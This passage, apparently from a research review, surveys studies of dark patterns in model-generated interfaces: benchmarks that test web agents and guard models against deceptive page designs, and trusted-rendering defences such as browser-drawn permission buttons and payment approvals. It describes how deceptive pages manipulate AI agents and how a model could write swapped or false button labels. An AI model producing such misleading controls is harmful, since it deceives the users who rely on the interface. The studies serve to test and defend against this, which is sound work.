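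A repair tool that doesn't check for problems first will also edit pages that have none. With the short prompt, GPT-4o made the fair pages worse in 56% of cases. With the longer one, it made a fair page worse only once. GPT-4o is several generations old, and newer models may make fewer mistakes. But if most pages are fair, even a small rate of damage could outweigh the benefits, so users would need an easy way to see the original. Schäfer and colleagues recommend letting users turn the repairs off.

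### Where the correct answers come from

All these scores depend on a person or program having judged which interfaces were bad, and researchers rarely base that judgment on what users do. One exception is *SusBench* (Guo, Wolfe and Wen, 2025), which added dark patterns to real consumer websites and recorded how 29 people responded. Most participants didn't notice the additions. They were particularly susceptible to preselected options, trick wording and hidden information, but resisted more obvious tactics.

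| Test | Basis for the correct answers |
|---|---|
| Uddin and Hajira | The generator's record of what it had altered |
| Mehta and colleagues | A model that added each fault and then confirmed it |
| Shi and colleagues | Labels from earlier datasets and the researchers |
| Sun and colleagues | Two annotators for 40 sites, one for the other 60 |
| Kocyigit and colleagues | The majority of three experts |
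| Schäfer and colleagues | The researchers' own ratings of each repair |
| Guo and colleagues | The behaviour of 29 people |

A generator records exactly what it changed, which makes a detector's mistakes easy to trace, but the record doesn't show whether the change would mislead anyone. An altered payload with a "Continue safely" button that deletes an account would surely mislead most people. If the page also displays a large warning about deletion, many users would understand that the button deletes their account, but the generator's label would stay the same.

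Experts can take such context into account, but they disagree. Those in Kocyigit and colleagues' study agreed only moderately (Fleiss' kappa of 0.57). They rejected one screenshot that *Dark Patterns at Scale* had published as an example of hidden costs, while the detector gave it the same label as the older paper. Counting this as the detector's mistake assumes that the experts were right. Experts also know what to look for, so they may notice a grey "Cancel" link that an ordinary customer would miss, or object to a pushy design that misleads nobody.

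Even behaviour is an imperfect guide to whether an interface misleads, since a user's choice doesn't prove that they hold a false belief. A better measure would be how many more people misunderstand the interface than misunderstand a plain version. Researchers could then check whether a detector's alarms match people's mistakes.

Labels based on users' answers would be expensive. Having 30 people judge each of AegisUI's 4,000 payloads would require 120,000 answers, and each estimate could still be off by as much as 18 percentage points. It would be more realistic to test a few hundred dialogs in which users cancel, pay or delete something. Generated labels could still provide most of the training data, with the users' answers kept for the final test.

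## Tests of whether models perceive a page as people do

A detector can match experts' labels without predicting what users will believe. Suppose experts label every dialog with a pale grey "Cancel membership" button as a dark pattern. A model can reproduce that label by measuring the button's contrast, but it would also need information about customers to estimate how many of them will think the button is disabled.

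To make a prediction like this, a model has to detect the grey text and identify which parts of the dialog attract attention and which parts people skip. It also has to estimate what people expect a button to do, given its wording and the pages they have used before. It should allow for haste, since people who click fast may press a button they haven't read. Customers differ, so the right answer is usually a percentage.

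Researchers have tested some of these abilities separately. They have also compared people with AI agents on the same pages, and the two largest comparisons gave conflicting results on how similar the agents are to people.

### Seeing small visual changes

In *DiffSpot*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models can spot small differences between two images of a web page. They took the HTML of a page, changed one property of one element, such as the colour of a button or the space between letters, and rendered the page before and after. A program rejected the pair if any pixel outside that element had changed. The final set has 3,900 pairs with one difference each, spread evenly over 13 properties and three levels of difficulty. Another 500 pairs show the same image twice, to catch models that invent differences.

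The researchers gave both pictures to 13 vision-language models and asked for a list of every visible difference, or a statement that there were none. These five models found the most:

| Model | All changes found | Easy changes | Hard changes | False alarms on identical pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40.7% | 60.5% | 22.7% | 1.6% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 36.4% | 54.2% | 18.6% | 12.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 34.4% | 52.5% | 18.2% | 8.6% |
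| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31.2% | 41.2% | 21.8% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 30.5% | 48.8% | 12.2% | 0.4% |

A language model decided whether each answer described the right change. In a sample of 477 decisions, at least two of three human reviewers agreed with it 97.1% of the time, so errors in scoring can't explain the low numbers.

The models' success depended much more on the kind of change than on its size. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 87.0% of the changes that rearranged a row of items, and Claude Opus 4.7 found 70.3% of the changes to text. No model found more than 26.7% of the changes to the direction of a colour gradient, and the median model found only 4.0% of the changes to line spacing. Across the 13 properties, the correlation between the number of pixels changed and the models' success was close to zero (−0.08).

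This is fairly encouraging for finding misleading interfaces, because a button's wording matters far more than its line spacing. Fading a "Cancel membership" button is most like changing its opacity, and the best model found 58.3% of opacity changes. But the game is easier than real checking in one respect, because the models could compare the page with an earlier version, and a program that checks a new dialog usually can't.

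Zhang and colleagues don't report a human score. People also miss small changes, which is one reason the researchers made the changes in code instead of asking annotators to find them. A model that overlooks a slightly rounder corner may be seeing the page as most people do. A checker benefits from seeing every detail, but a model meant to predict users should also miss what they miss, and a score for noticing details doesn't measure that.

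### Judging attention, intention and usability

A model that detects a button may still fail to predict whether people will notice it. *Reasoning for Mobile User Experience with Multimodal LLMs* (Mao, Fang and colleagues, 2026) tests models with 2,000 questions about real screenshots, divided into eight tasks. The questions cover layout, content consistency, and visual hierarchy (which elements look most important). The researchers concluded that current models "remain fundamentally limited" at this kind of reasoning.

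*GUIDE* (2026) describes a test of whether models can follow what a user is doing in software. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the best scores for recognizing the user's current behaviour (45.6%) and predicting their intention (72.6%). GPT-4o correctly judged whether the user needed help 49.7% of the time, which rose to 87.8% when the researchers told it what the user was doing. Recognizing the user's situation therefore seems to have been the hard part. It would probably be harder still with a misleading dialog, because a user who has just pressed the wrong button may look satisfied.

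Other researchers have trained agents to judge whole websites by using them. In *Training Computer Use Agents to Assess the Usability of Graphical User Interfaces* (Gao, Reinecke and colleagues, 2026), a coding agent built 879 working imitations of popular sites, then made 1,707 damaged versions, each breaking one of eight design rules, such as giving feedback for every action or letting users undo their actions. Seventeen people with a design background also compared 510 pairs of undamaged imitations and chose the more usable site in each.

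The training relies on comparisons because nobody has an agreed absolute scale for usability. The model learns to give the sound version a higher score than the damaged version by at least a fixed margin. If s₁ is the sound version's score, s₂ the damaged version's and m the margin, the usual penalty in this kind of training is

max(0, m − (s₁ − s₂)),

which falls to zero once the gap reaches m.

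Training raised the agents' AUC, the chance that a model ranks a random good example above a random bad one, by 22.6%. The best trained agent did 18.1% better than much larger models. The labels it learned from were imperfect. When three of the researchers inspected 47 sites without knowing which were damaged, all three judged the damaged site less usable in only 75% of cases.

An interface can also be usable without being honest. The cancellation dialog with swapped labels is short, tidy and quick to use, and a customer who presses the wrong button meets no difficulty. The dialog might even score high on usability because nothing interrupts the mistake. An agent trained this way is more likely to catch a "Cancel membership" button that does nothing, since that breaks the rule about feedback.

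Gao and colleagues suggest that their scores could also serve as a reward for training models that write interfaces. Training on them would probably produce smoother dialogs, but a company would still have to check that the labels were true.

### People and agents on the same shopping sites

A more direct method is to give people and models the same pages and record what they do. Guo and colleagues tested five AI agents as well as people in their experiment with dark patterns on real consumer websites. A browser extension inserted one of nine types of dark pattern into a live page while a person or an agent carried out an ordinary task, such as adding a jacket to a shopping bag. It then recorded the response. The experiment used 313 tasks on 55 websites, and each of the 29 people did 10 to 20 of them.

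Three of the agents used a program called Browser Use, with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Claude Sonnet 4 as the underlying model. Browser Use supplies the model with a screenshot and a list of elements from the page's HTML. The other two, from OpenAI and Anthropic, worked from screenshots alone. People avoided the dark patterns 67.5% of the time, and the agents between 62.4% and 68.3% of the time. The rates of avoidance for each type were:

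| Dark pattern | People | Three agents with page structure | Two agents with screenshots only |
|---|---|---|---|
| False hierarchy | 100% | 100% | 95–100% |
| Forced action | 92% | 91–92% | 83–85% |
| Fake social proof | 91% | 93–94% | 93% |
| Pop-up advertisement | 86% | 93–100% | 66% |
| Confirmshaming | 85% | 88–94% | 83–97% |
| Disguised advertisement | 60% | 45–69% | 84% |
| Trick wording | 47% | 43–52% | 34–44% |
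| Preselection | 44% | 13–37% | 19–24% |
| Hidden information | 18% | 8–9% | 9–15% |

The types of design that misled people also tended to mislead agents. Across the nine types, the correlation with people, calculated from the published rates, is between 0.96 and 0.98 for agents given the page structure and about 0.90 for agents given only screenshots. This is the best evidence that a model could predict which types of design will mislead people.

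The two groups of agents differed most on advertisements. Some pop-ups had a close button that was hard to see. Browser Use found the button in the HTML and drew a box around it, so its agents usually closed the pop-up, while the screenshot-only agents often clicked the advertisement. The screenshot-only agents did better on disguised advertisements. On the Starbucks site, the extension added a false button near the real checkout button, with the word "Advertisement" in small type above it. Browser Use drew its box around the false button but not the word, which may have made the button look genuine. The agents that saw the screenshot as a whole had a better chance of connecting the word to the button.

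For both kinds of advertisement, people's rates were closer to those of the agents that read the page structure than to those of the agents that saw only the screen, even though people also see only the screen. This may be chance, because no difference between people and agents on any single type was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. But each rate comes from only about 30 to 45 encounters and could be off by as much as 18 percentage points, so the experiment was too small to show that people and agents respond alike, even though it found no clear difference.

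Equal rates can also have different causes. One trick-wording example offered the buttons "I want no notification" and "I do not want no notification". Both people and agents avoided the trap in trick wording about half the time, which is the rate expected from chance, so they may have been guessing. In interviews, several participants said they had barely read the pop-ups, and one described clicking the second option as a reflex. The agents presumably processed all of the text and misunderstood it.

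The measure of hidden information is doubtful for another reason. In the published example, the page had a line reading "See extra fee of the product", and the extension counted anyone who didn't click it as having fallen for the pattern. Some of those people probably guessed there was a fee and didn't care how much it was.

### Agents that avoid dark patterns by failing

An agent can also appear careful because it is incompetent. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* describes TrickyArena, a set of four invented websites (a shop, a health portal, a streaming service and a news site) on which researchers can turn 14 dark patterns on and off. The researchers tested six agents, all running GPT-4o, in 88 situations that each had one dark pattern, and ran each situation three times. On average, the agents fell for the pattern 41% of the time.

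The average conceals a very wide range, from 12% for an agent called Agent-E to 72% for one called Skyvern. Agent-E looks like the safest choice until one checks whether it did its job:

| Agent | Fell for the pattern | Finished the task and avoided the pattern | Failed the task and avoided the pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skyvern | 72% | 16% | 12% |
| BrowserUse | 69% | 14% | 17% |
| DoBrowser | 46% | 16% | 38% |
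| VisualWebArena | 31% | 13% | 56% |
| WebArena | 15% | 18% | 67% |
| Agent-E | 12% | 22% | 66% |

The researchers watched recordings of 50 runs in which the weaker agents had failed the task and avoided the dark pattern. In most of them, the agent got stuck in a loop or gave up before reaching the part of the site where the pattern could affect it, such as a checkout where it might buy an unwanted warranty.

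Comparing the agents only on the tasks they finished is fairer. Agent-E finished 29.9% of all tasks. It both finished and fell for the pattern in 8.3% of all tasks, or about 28% of those it finished (8.3 / 29.9). The same calculation gives 72% for Skyvern. Agent-E still does better, but its 12% greatly underestimates how often it would fall for the pattern if it worked reliably.

Some of the agents' behaviour had no human equivalent. On the news site, BrowserUse ignored an advertisement asking for donations when that was the only dark pattern, but pressed "donate now" when three pop-ups appeared as well. It was reading the HTML without any picture of the page, so it could press buttons behind an open pop-up, which a person would have had to close first.

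The researchers also changed the code of a subscription pop-up in ways that barely affected its appearance. People would hardly notice such changes, so an agent that perceived pages as people do should respond as before. BrowserUse's success at the task dropped by 83%, and the pop-up deceived it 42% less often. DoBrowser stopped completing the task altogether. These figures come from a few runs on one pop-up, but the effects are large enough to show that an agent's response can depend on code that users don't see.

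Researchers tested three agents with and without pictures of the screen. With pictures, all three completed fewer tasks, and two fell for dark patterns more often.

### A test on which agents did much worse than people

Cuvin, Zhu and Yang (2025), in *DECEPTICON*, compared agents with a larger group of people and found no such similarity. They used 600 tasks on generated websites and 100 on saved copies of real ones, and recruited 200 people who didn't know the study was about dark patterns. On the generated sites, the dark patterns produced their intended result in 31.0% of people's attempts. For the six agents, the rate ranged from 59.6% to 78.5%.

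The dark patterns were clearly the cause. On copies of the generated sites without them, every agent completed at least 98.7% of the tasks, and none ended up with the unwanted result. The rates on the sites with dark patterns were:

| Dark pattern | People | GPT-5 | Range for six agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sneaking | 55% | 63% | 50–86% |
| Obstruction | 44% | 96% | 86–100% |
| Forced action | 34% | 65% | 46–72% |
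| Misdirection | 23% | 51% | 47–66% |
| Urgency | 23% | 77% | 50–88% |
| Social proof | 18% | 89% | 60–94% |

The agents didn't share people's weaknesses either. Social proof, such as a message that many others have bought a product, was the least effective pattern against people but one of the most effective against agents. Across the six categories, the correlation between people's rates and each agent's is between about −0.1 and 0.4. Six categories are too few for a precise estimate, but these correlations are far lower than those in Guo and colleagues' results, which are 0.90 and above.

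People fell for about a third of the dark patterns in both experiments, so the results differ mainly for agents. GPT-5 fell for 32% in one and 71% in the other. The difference in tasks probably explains more of this gap than the difference in surrounding software. An agent sent to buy a jacket can easily decline an irrelevant free trial. But some of Cuvin and colleagues' tasks required judgment, such as buying the "best" air fryer. For those tasks, a claim that one air fryer is popular or nearly sold out looks like useful information. Models tend to accept such claims, which experienced shoppers tend to discount.

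Longer reasoning could make a model more likely to fall for dark patterns. In the air fryer task, a pop-up warned that "Air Fryer B" would soon be gone forever. Limited to 256 tokens (small pieces of text) of reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash dismissed the pop-up as "classic marketing" and bought another model. With a limit of 16,384 tokens, it closed the pop-up but later reasoned that the promotion "could be a clue that it's a worthwhile product", and bought Air Fryer B. Over the whole test, the higher limit raised the share of dark patterns it fell for from 38.5% to 71.2%.

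Larger models also did worse within the Qwen2.5-VL family, where the smallest fell for 43.8% of the dark patterns and the largest for 73.7%. Cuvin and colleagues conclude that more capable models are more vulnerable. Their conclusion is only partly convincing, because the smallest model completed just 11.7% of the tasks and may have avoided many patterns by failing, like the weak agents in TrickyArena. GPT-5 also fell for fewer patterns than the older GPT-4o, 70.8% compared with 78.5%.

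All the agents in these three comparisons ran on models from 2025 or earlier. Newer models are much better at using computers, so they should fail fewer tasks by accident and reach more of the dark patterns. Their success at ordinary tasks is a poor predictor of how they will respond to those patterns.

### Recognizing a dark pattern and avoiding it

Cuvin and colleagues also tested models as guards, which watch the pages an agent visits and report any dark pattern. They counted the tasks in which the guard correctly identified the pattern at least once, and the individual steps on which its report was correct:

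| Guard model | Tasks in which it identified the pattern | Steps reported correctly |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73% | 32% |
| GPT-5 | 69% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 66% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63% | 39% |

GPT-4o has the best score in one column and the worst in the other. A guard gets a new chance at every step, so it can do well on tasks without being reliable. If it has a chance p of being right on any one step and k independent chances, it will be right at least once with probability

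1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A guard that is right with probability p = 0.32 on each independent attempt would be right at least once 69% of the time in three attempts and 79% in four. GPT-4o's 73% is therefore roughly what to expect from a guard that is usually wrong but gets several attempts. GPT-5 was more consistent. Neither column measures false alarms on honest pages.

A correct warning didn't always help the agent. In a separate test, the researchers told four agents which category of dark pattern was present, as if a perfect guard had found it. They still fell for 46% of the patterns on average, compared with 75% without any warning and 63% with a general description of dark patterns. In TrickyArena, too, agents told how to avoid a specific pattern fell for it 43% of the time, although that test covered only two situations.

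Some agents recognized the deception themselves and still chose wrongly. One was asked whether it opposed not letting a website pass personal data to other companies. It identified the double negative as deceptive, correctly worked out that "oppose not allowing" means "allow", and decided that it didn't want to allow sharing, but then answered "Yes", which allowed it.

GPT-5's scores suggest that this kind of failure is common. As a guard, it identified the dark pattern in 69% of tasks, and as an agent, it fell for the pattern in 70.8%. If both figures cover the same tasks, it must have done both in at least 39.8% of them (69 + 70.8 − 100). It could recognize those patterns when looking for them but fell for them, at least some of the time, when working on something else. Similarly, some people know about dark patterns and click through them anyway.

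### Models as stand-ins for users

Guo and colleagues argue that agents could run the first tests of a design, before any customer sees it. An agent can try a dialog hundreds of times overnight. It can also try dialogs that would be unethical to test on people, such as one that exploits anxiety. The researchers limit the claim to young, well-educated people who often shop online, because their participants had a median age of 25 and none was older than 37. They also want agents' results checked against human data.

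One objection is that a model with human weaknesses will miss the designs that mislead humans. If an agent presses "Cancel membership", sees the dialog close and reports that the membership has ended when it hasn't, it has made the same mistake a customer would and given the company false assurance.

The objection holds when the company asks the model whether a page is honest, but not when it has the agent use the page and checks the result. Suppose a page misleads people, and let q be the chance that it misleads the model too. If asked whether the page is honest, the model can object only when it hasn't been misled, so it catches the page with a probability of roughly 1 − q. (The guard results suggest it may do somewhat better, since a model can sometimes recognize a pattern it would fall for.) Alternatively, the company can tell the agent to cancel a membership, ask it afterwards whether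 the membership has ended, and compare the answer with the account's records. The answer and the records disagree whenever the agent makes the mistake, so the chance of catching the page is q. If q is 0.8, the first method catches about 20% of such pages and the second 80%.

A model's human-like errors are useful as long as the real outcome can be checked elsewhere, such as in the server's records for a test account. Detecting swapped labels doesn't require a model that sees or thinks like a person, because any agent that can read will press "Cancel membership" and treat the membership as cancelled.

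An agent's success is weak evidence that people will succeed when a design depends on human perception or habit. If a button is so pale that people think it's disabled, an agent that reads the HTML may still treat it as an ordinary button. An agent also doesn't dismiss pop-ups by reflex or tire of them, so it can't reproduce the hurried clicks that made people fall for the attacks in the clickjacking experiments.

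An agent's failure can also be a false alarm. Cuvin and colleagues' agents fell for social proof about five times as often as people did, so a company that relied on them might spend time removing customer counts that mislead few people. Comparing the agent's results on the suspicious dialog and a plain version would filter out some false alarms, because an agent that struggles with both is probably just bad at the task. It wouldn't filter out false alarms about social proof, because social proof does affect agents more than people.

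Differences between users are the hardest part to imitate. The percentage from a thousand runs of one model reflects variation in that model's output, not variation among customers. Developers can instruct a model to act as an older customer or one who reads English poorly, but Guo and colleagues didn't test such instructions, so their work doesn't show whether the model would make the same mistakes as an older customer. A company that wants to know whether a dialog confuses people over 70 still has to ask people in that age group.

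## Designs in which trusted software draws the important controls

A page that a model writes on request may exist for only a few minutes, which is too short to test it on older customers, since that can take weeks. An application can avoid part of this problem by not letting the model write the riskiest controls. In this approach, called trusted rendering, the model arranges ordinary content, such as explanations, pictures and tables. Software that the model can't influence draws the few controls with serious consequences and bases each label on the action that the control performs. Most of the evidence for trusted rendering comes from operating systems, browsers and banks, not from generated interfaces.

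### The cancellation dialog with trusted buttons

In the dialog with swapped labels, the model chose each button's text and the event the button sent, so it could pair them wrongly. With trusted rendering, the model chooses only the action and the position. For example, it might place a control for ending the membership on the left. The application looks up that action and draws a button reading "Cancel membership: no payments after 31 May", with the date from the customer's account. If the model swaps the two controls, each label moves with its action and stays true.

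If a(c) is again what control c does, the label is now

label(c) = L(a(c)),

where L is a list of labels that the developers wrote in advance. A trusted button can have a false label only if L is wrong or the server doesn't do what it should. The developers can check both with a test account, without looking at every page the model writes. The application can also wait for the server before it displays "Your membership has ended", so that a failed request doesn't look like a successful one.

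A2UI's catalogue could include such a button, provided that the component has no text field for the agent to fill in.

### User-driven access control

The most thorough study of this idea predates generated interfaces. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues looked for a better way to give apps access to cameras, locations and other private resources. At the time, Android asked for permission when people installed an app, and the app kept its access permanently. Apple's iOS interrupted people to ask for permission the first time an app requested access.

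The researchers proposed "access control gadgets", buttons that an app places on its own screen but that the operating system draws. Pressing the camera gadget takes a picture and gives the app permission to have it, so the system doesn't need to ask separately. The system takes the photo itself and gives it to the app, so the app can't save the permission and use it to take another photo later.

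The app can't change the gadget's pixels. The gadget must be opaque and completely visible, and if anything covers part of it, it turns grey and stops working. It must also stay in one place for at least 200 milliseconds before it accepts a press. One aim was to stop an app from placing false labels over the copy and paste buttons to reverse their meaning, which is almost the same trick as swapping the labels in the cancellation dialog.

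To estimate the benefit, they examined 631 known security flaws in Chrome and Firefox and found 70 that involved access to users' resources. They judged that their design would have eliminated 36 of the 44 in Chrome (82%) and 25 of the 26 in Firefox (96%), including all five clickjacking flaws, but they did not test this by attacking the prototype. Those 61 flaws are only about 10% of the 631.

The researchers also surveyed 139 people, over 40% of whom wrongly believed that an app could read the clipboard only when they pasted something. In another survey, of 186 people, most thought that an app shouldn't be able to use the camera, send a text message or find their location before they pressed the relevant button. So the gadgets would help prevent misunderstanding by making many people's existing beliefs true. But the participants were mostly male, and the surveys used screenshots of ordinary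 apps and didn't test whether people understood the gadgets.

The approach seemed practical for most apps, since 95 of 100 popular Android apps could have worked without permanent access to any resource. *User Interactions and Permission Use on Android*, a later study, similarly suggests that apps may not need separate permission dialogs for resources they use mostly in response to a user's action. It recommends a distinct authorization for background use, when the user hasn't pressed a button to show what they want.

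Trusted rendering is better at preventing actions users don't want than at ensuring that the actions they do want happen. Roesner and colleagues weren't very worried about forged gadgets, because a fake camera button can't give an app access to the camera. But a fake "Cancel membership" button that does nothing keeps the customer paying. To prevent this, an application would also have to stop the model from drawing ordinary buttons that look like trusted ones, or display the membership's real status somewhere the model can't imitate.

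### Permission buttons drawn by the browser

Chrome now uses a similar design. In January 2026, it introduced a location button that a website can place on a page but that the browser draws, according to Chrome for Developers' *Introducing the &lt;geolocation&gt; HTML element* (2026). Chrome 151 added a button for the camera and microphone, and Chrome Platform Status' *Capability elements* describes separate buttons for each. Chromium's *Technical README* explains that the browser normally shows its own confirmation after a user presses one of these buttons, so granting access takes two steps.

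Before this, a website could open the browser's permission dialog with a script, sometimes as soon as the page loaded. Browser makers had considered requiring users to click somewhere on the page first, but the W3C meeting notes *Page Embedded Permission Control* (2024) record that this "isn't much of a filter". People click on pages for many reasons. A click on a button that reads "Use location" is much better evidence that they want to share their location.

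WICG's *The HTML Permission Elements*, a draft specification that isn't a W3C standard, sets detailed limits on how a page can present these buttons:

| Rule | Problem it addresses |
|---|---|
| The browser, not the page, normally chooses the label | False descriptions |
| Text and background must be opaque, with a contrast of at least 3 | Faint or invisible text |
| Size, font weight and spacing must stay within set ranges | Tiny, stretched or illegible buttons |
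| The whole button must be visible, with nothing over it | Clickjacking |
| The button ignores clicks for 500 milliseconds after it appears, moves or becomes uncovered | Hurried clicks |
| Only a real user's click counts | Scripts that press the button |
| No more than three buttons for the same permission can work on a page | Pages full of permission buttons |

A browser can apply these rules to every page automatically, although its contrast rule is weaker than the 4.5 in the accessibility guidelines.

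Breaking some of the rules leaves the button visible but makes it do nothing when pressed. In an example from Frontend Masters' *The Enforced Accessibility of the Geolocation Element*, a developer triggers this by making the text orange on a white background, a contrast of only about 2. This failure is safe for a location request, because the site doesn't get the location, but it would be bad for a cancellation, because the customer would face another button that doesn't work. If a model made a trusted "Cancel membership" button too pale, the application should correct the colour or replace the whole dialog with a plain one.

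Companies that tried an earlier version of the buttons reported good results. Cisco found that people who had first denied access later granted it about 10% of the time with the old prompts and more than 65% of the time with the button (Viana and Le, 2026, *Introducing the &lt;usermedia&gt; HTML element*). Google Meet received 17% fewer complaints about microphones that didn't work. Immobiliare.it, an Italian property site, had 20% more successful location requests.

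These figures show that the buttons help people share something, but not that they prevent anyone from being misled, because a deceptive button could also raise the number of grants. Somebody who can't be heard on a video call probably wants to turn on the microphone, so much of the increase is likely to be welcome. A better test would be to ask people afterwards what they had allowed, which many people in the earlier experiment with camera dialogs couldn't say.

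Browsers that don't support the new buttons show whatever substitute the website provides, usually an ordinary button. People using those browsers don't get the protection and have no obvious way to tell.

### Payment approvals tied to an amount and a payee

Banks have faced this problem for longer, because a criminal who controls a customer's computer can change a payment while the screen still shows the original. One solution is to show the customer the payment's real details through a separate channel before they approve it. *User-friendly Manual Transfer of Authenticated Online Banking Transaction Data* (2016) calls this principle "What You See Is What You Sign".

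EU law requires a version of this design for many online payments. Under *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018), the bank or other payment company must make the payer aware of the amount and the payee. The payer's approval produces a code that is valid only for that amount and payee. The company must also protect the information on the screen from tampering.

The regulation doesn't prescribe a formula, but a bank could calculate the code as

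code = f(k, amount, payee, n),

where k is a secret key, n is a number that the bank uses only once, and f is a function whose result changes unpredictably if any input changes. Suppose a customer approves €40 to a gym and malware then changes the payee. The bank calculates the code for the new payee, gets a different result and refuses the payment.

But if the malware changes the payee before the customer approves, the code will be valid for the wrong payment. The customer can stop the payment only by reading the approval message and noticing the difference, and many people don't.

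In an experiment with a simulated bank, participants received text messages that contained an approval code and the destination account number. The researchers sometimes changed the number. Attacks succeeded 21% of the time when they changed five or more digits and 61% of the time when they changed only one, according to Innovations Report's *Human error puts online banking security at risk*. In a later German study by the Institut für Internet-Sicherheit (2017), 65% of participants didn't compare the account number with the one they had meant to use, and 70% didn't check the amount.

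Like the camera dialogs, these approval messages were accurate, but many people didn't check them. Checking them meant comparing long account numbers, which is unusually tedious. "Cancel membership" is much easier to check, and a customer who came to cancel already has the right words in mind. A trusted cancellation button would probably have a lower failure rate, though nobody in these studies tested one.

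Software can also take over some of the checking. The EU's planned Payment Services Regulation would extend a requirement for payment companies to compare the payee's name with the account number and warn the payer if they don't match, according to Morrison Foerster's *PSD3 and the Payment Services Regulation*. The Council of the EU adopted its position by 27 votes to 0 on 29 October 2026, but Parliament still has to vote (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). The payee-checking rules would apply 27 months after the regulation enters into force, according to the law firm Arthur Cox.

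In a German consumer survey, only 16% of scam victims recognized the scam after a warning from their bank, and many took the warning as confirmation that they were doing the right thing, according to heise online's *Digital payment transactions*. The 16% figure covers only victims, so it leaves out anyone whom a warning saved from a scam.

The payment rules would do little to protect a customer who pressed a false "Cancel membership" button. A payer has to approve the first of a series of equal payments to the same payee, but the payment company may let the later ones through without asking again. This saves people who want to keep a membership from approving every payment, but someone who wrongly believes they have cancelled may see no approval screen that could correct them.

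### Controls that must survive

A model can also mislead by leaving out a control, even one that trusted software would draw if the model's output called for it. *Generative UI as an Accessibility Bridge* (Ryskeldiev, 2026) describes an accidental case. Ryskeldiev and his colleagues built a browser extension that used GPT-4o to rewrite shopping pages for blind people who use screen readers. The model put headings in a sensible order and removed clutter, but on one Amazon page it also dropped the link to an extended warranty.

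The extension was otherwise very useful. Fifteen screen-reader users tried it on Mercari, a second-hand marketplace, and rated the fully rewritten page 5.0 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.14 for the original. The median task time fell from about 130 seconds to about 25. But a user who had only the rewritten Amazon page would have had no reason to suspect that a warranty was available.

The researchers responded by requiring each rewritten page to have a semantic similarity of at least 90% to the original and by restoring missing product links. The similarity score is a reasonable protection against rewriting a page beyond recognition, but it is a weak test for a single missing option. The tested pages scored between 91.6% and 99.4%, so the threshold would have accepted all of them. Swapping two labels would probably barely change the score, because the page would still contain the same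 words.

Restoring links is a more direct solution. If M is the set of controls that a page must have and G is the set in the generated page, the application can check that

M ⊆ G

and add whatever is missing. For the cancellation dialog, M would contain the controls for ending and keeping the membership. The version that offers only pausing or keeping the membership would fail.

The shopping extension could take its list from the original page, but a page that a model writes from scratch has no original, so somebody has to write the list. Ryskeldiev suggests that designers specify "generation policies" instead of layouts. A policy would state which elements the model must keep (such as the price and the shipping option), which ones it may rearrange, which changes need the user's approval, and what happens if generation fails. He hasn't tested whether such policies prevent misunderstandings.

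Some participants asked how they could see what had changed and return to the original page. Both features would help if a policy left something out, but few people would compare two versions of a page every time they shopped.

### Context, habit and the choice of controls

Trusted software that draws a button controls the button's label but not the text around it. Roesner and colleagues give the example of a game of noughts and crosses in which the circles are location buttons. The operating system draws every button correctly, but the player still shares their location without meaning to. In the cancellation dialog, a model could write "The button below only pauses your membership" above a trusted "Cancel membership" button. It could also draw a much larger ordinary button for another offer beside the trusted one.

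The application can reduce this risk by drawing more of the page itself. If it draws both buttons at equal size and the question above them, the model is much less able to mislead users. But this gives up some of the flexibility that made a generated interface attractive.

A confirmation screen can correct a misleading page too, but only if people read it. Roesner and colleagues argue that people learn to ignore prompts because most appear after they have already decided to act. Their gadgets avoid this by treating the action itself as permission. An application could follow the same principle by letting people cancel with one clearly labelled button and saving confirmations for actions they can't undo, such as deleting files.

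Somebody also has to decide which controls the trusted software should draw. An operating system has a fairly short list of resources to protect, such as cameras and microphones, and the payment rules name two facts, the amount and the payee. A general-purpose chatbot has no such list, and even a newsletter box or a "Reply all" button can have consequences that people regret. If the list is too short, the model will write some harmful labels, but if it is too long, people will see so many official-looking buttons that they stop paying attention to them.

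Developers may also resist the limits on design. Roesner and colleagues found that a standard gadget with a choice of colours and similar settings could have replaced 40 of the 55 relevant buttons in existing Android apps. The other 15 needed more design freedom or a change to the app.

Trusted rendering also depends on who writes the labels. With browser permissions and bank approvals, the software that draws the control doesn't belong to the website making the request. But a gym that generates its own cancellation dialog would probably write the list L itself. The list would protect its customers from a model's mistakes and from outsiders who plant instructions, but not from a gym that wants to confuse them. Amazon didn't need a model to make an "End Membership" button that only opened the cancellation process. If customers can't trust a company, a bank or app store that handles the payments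 would be a better choice to draw the button, because it could also stop the payments.
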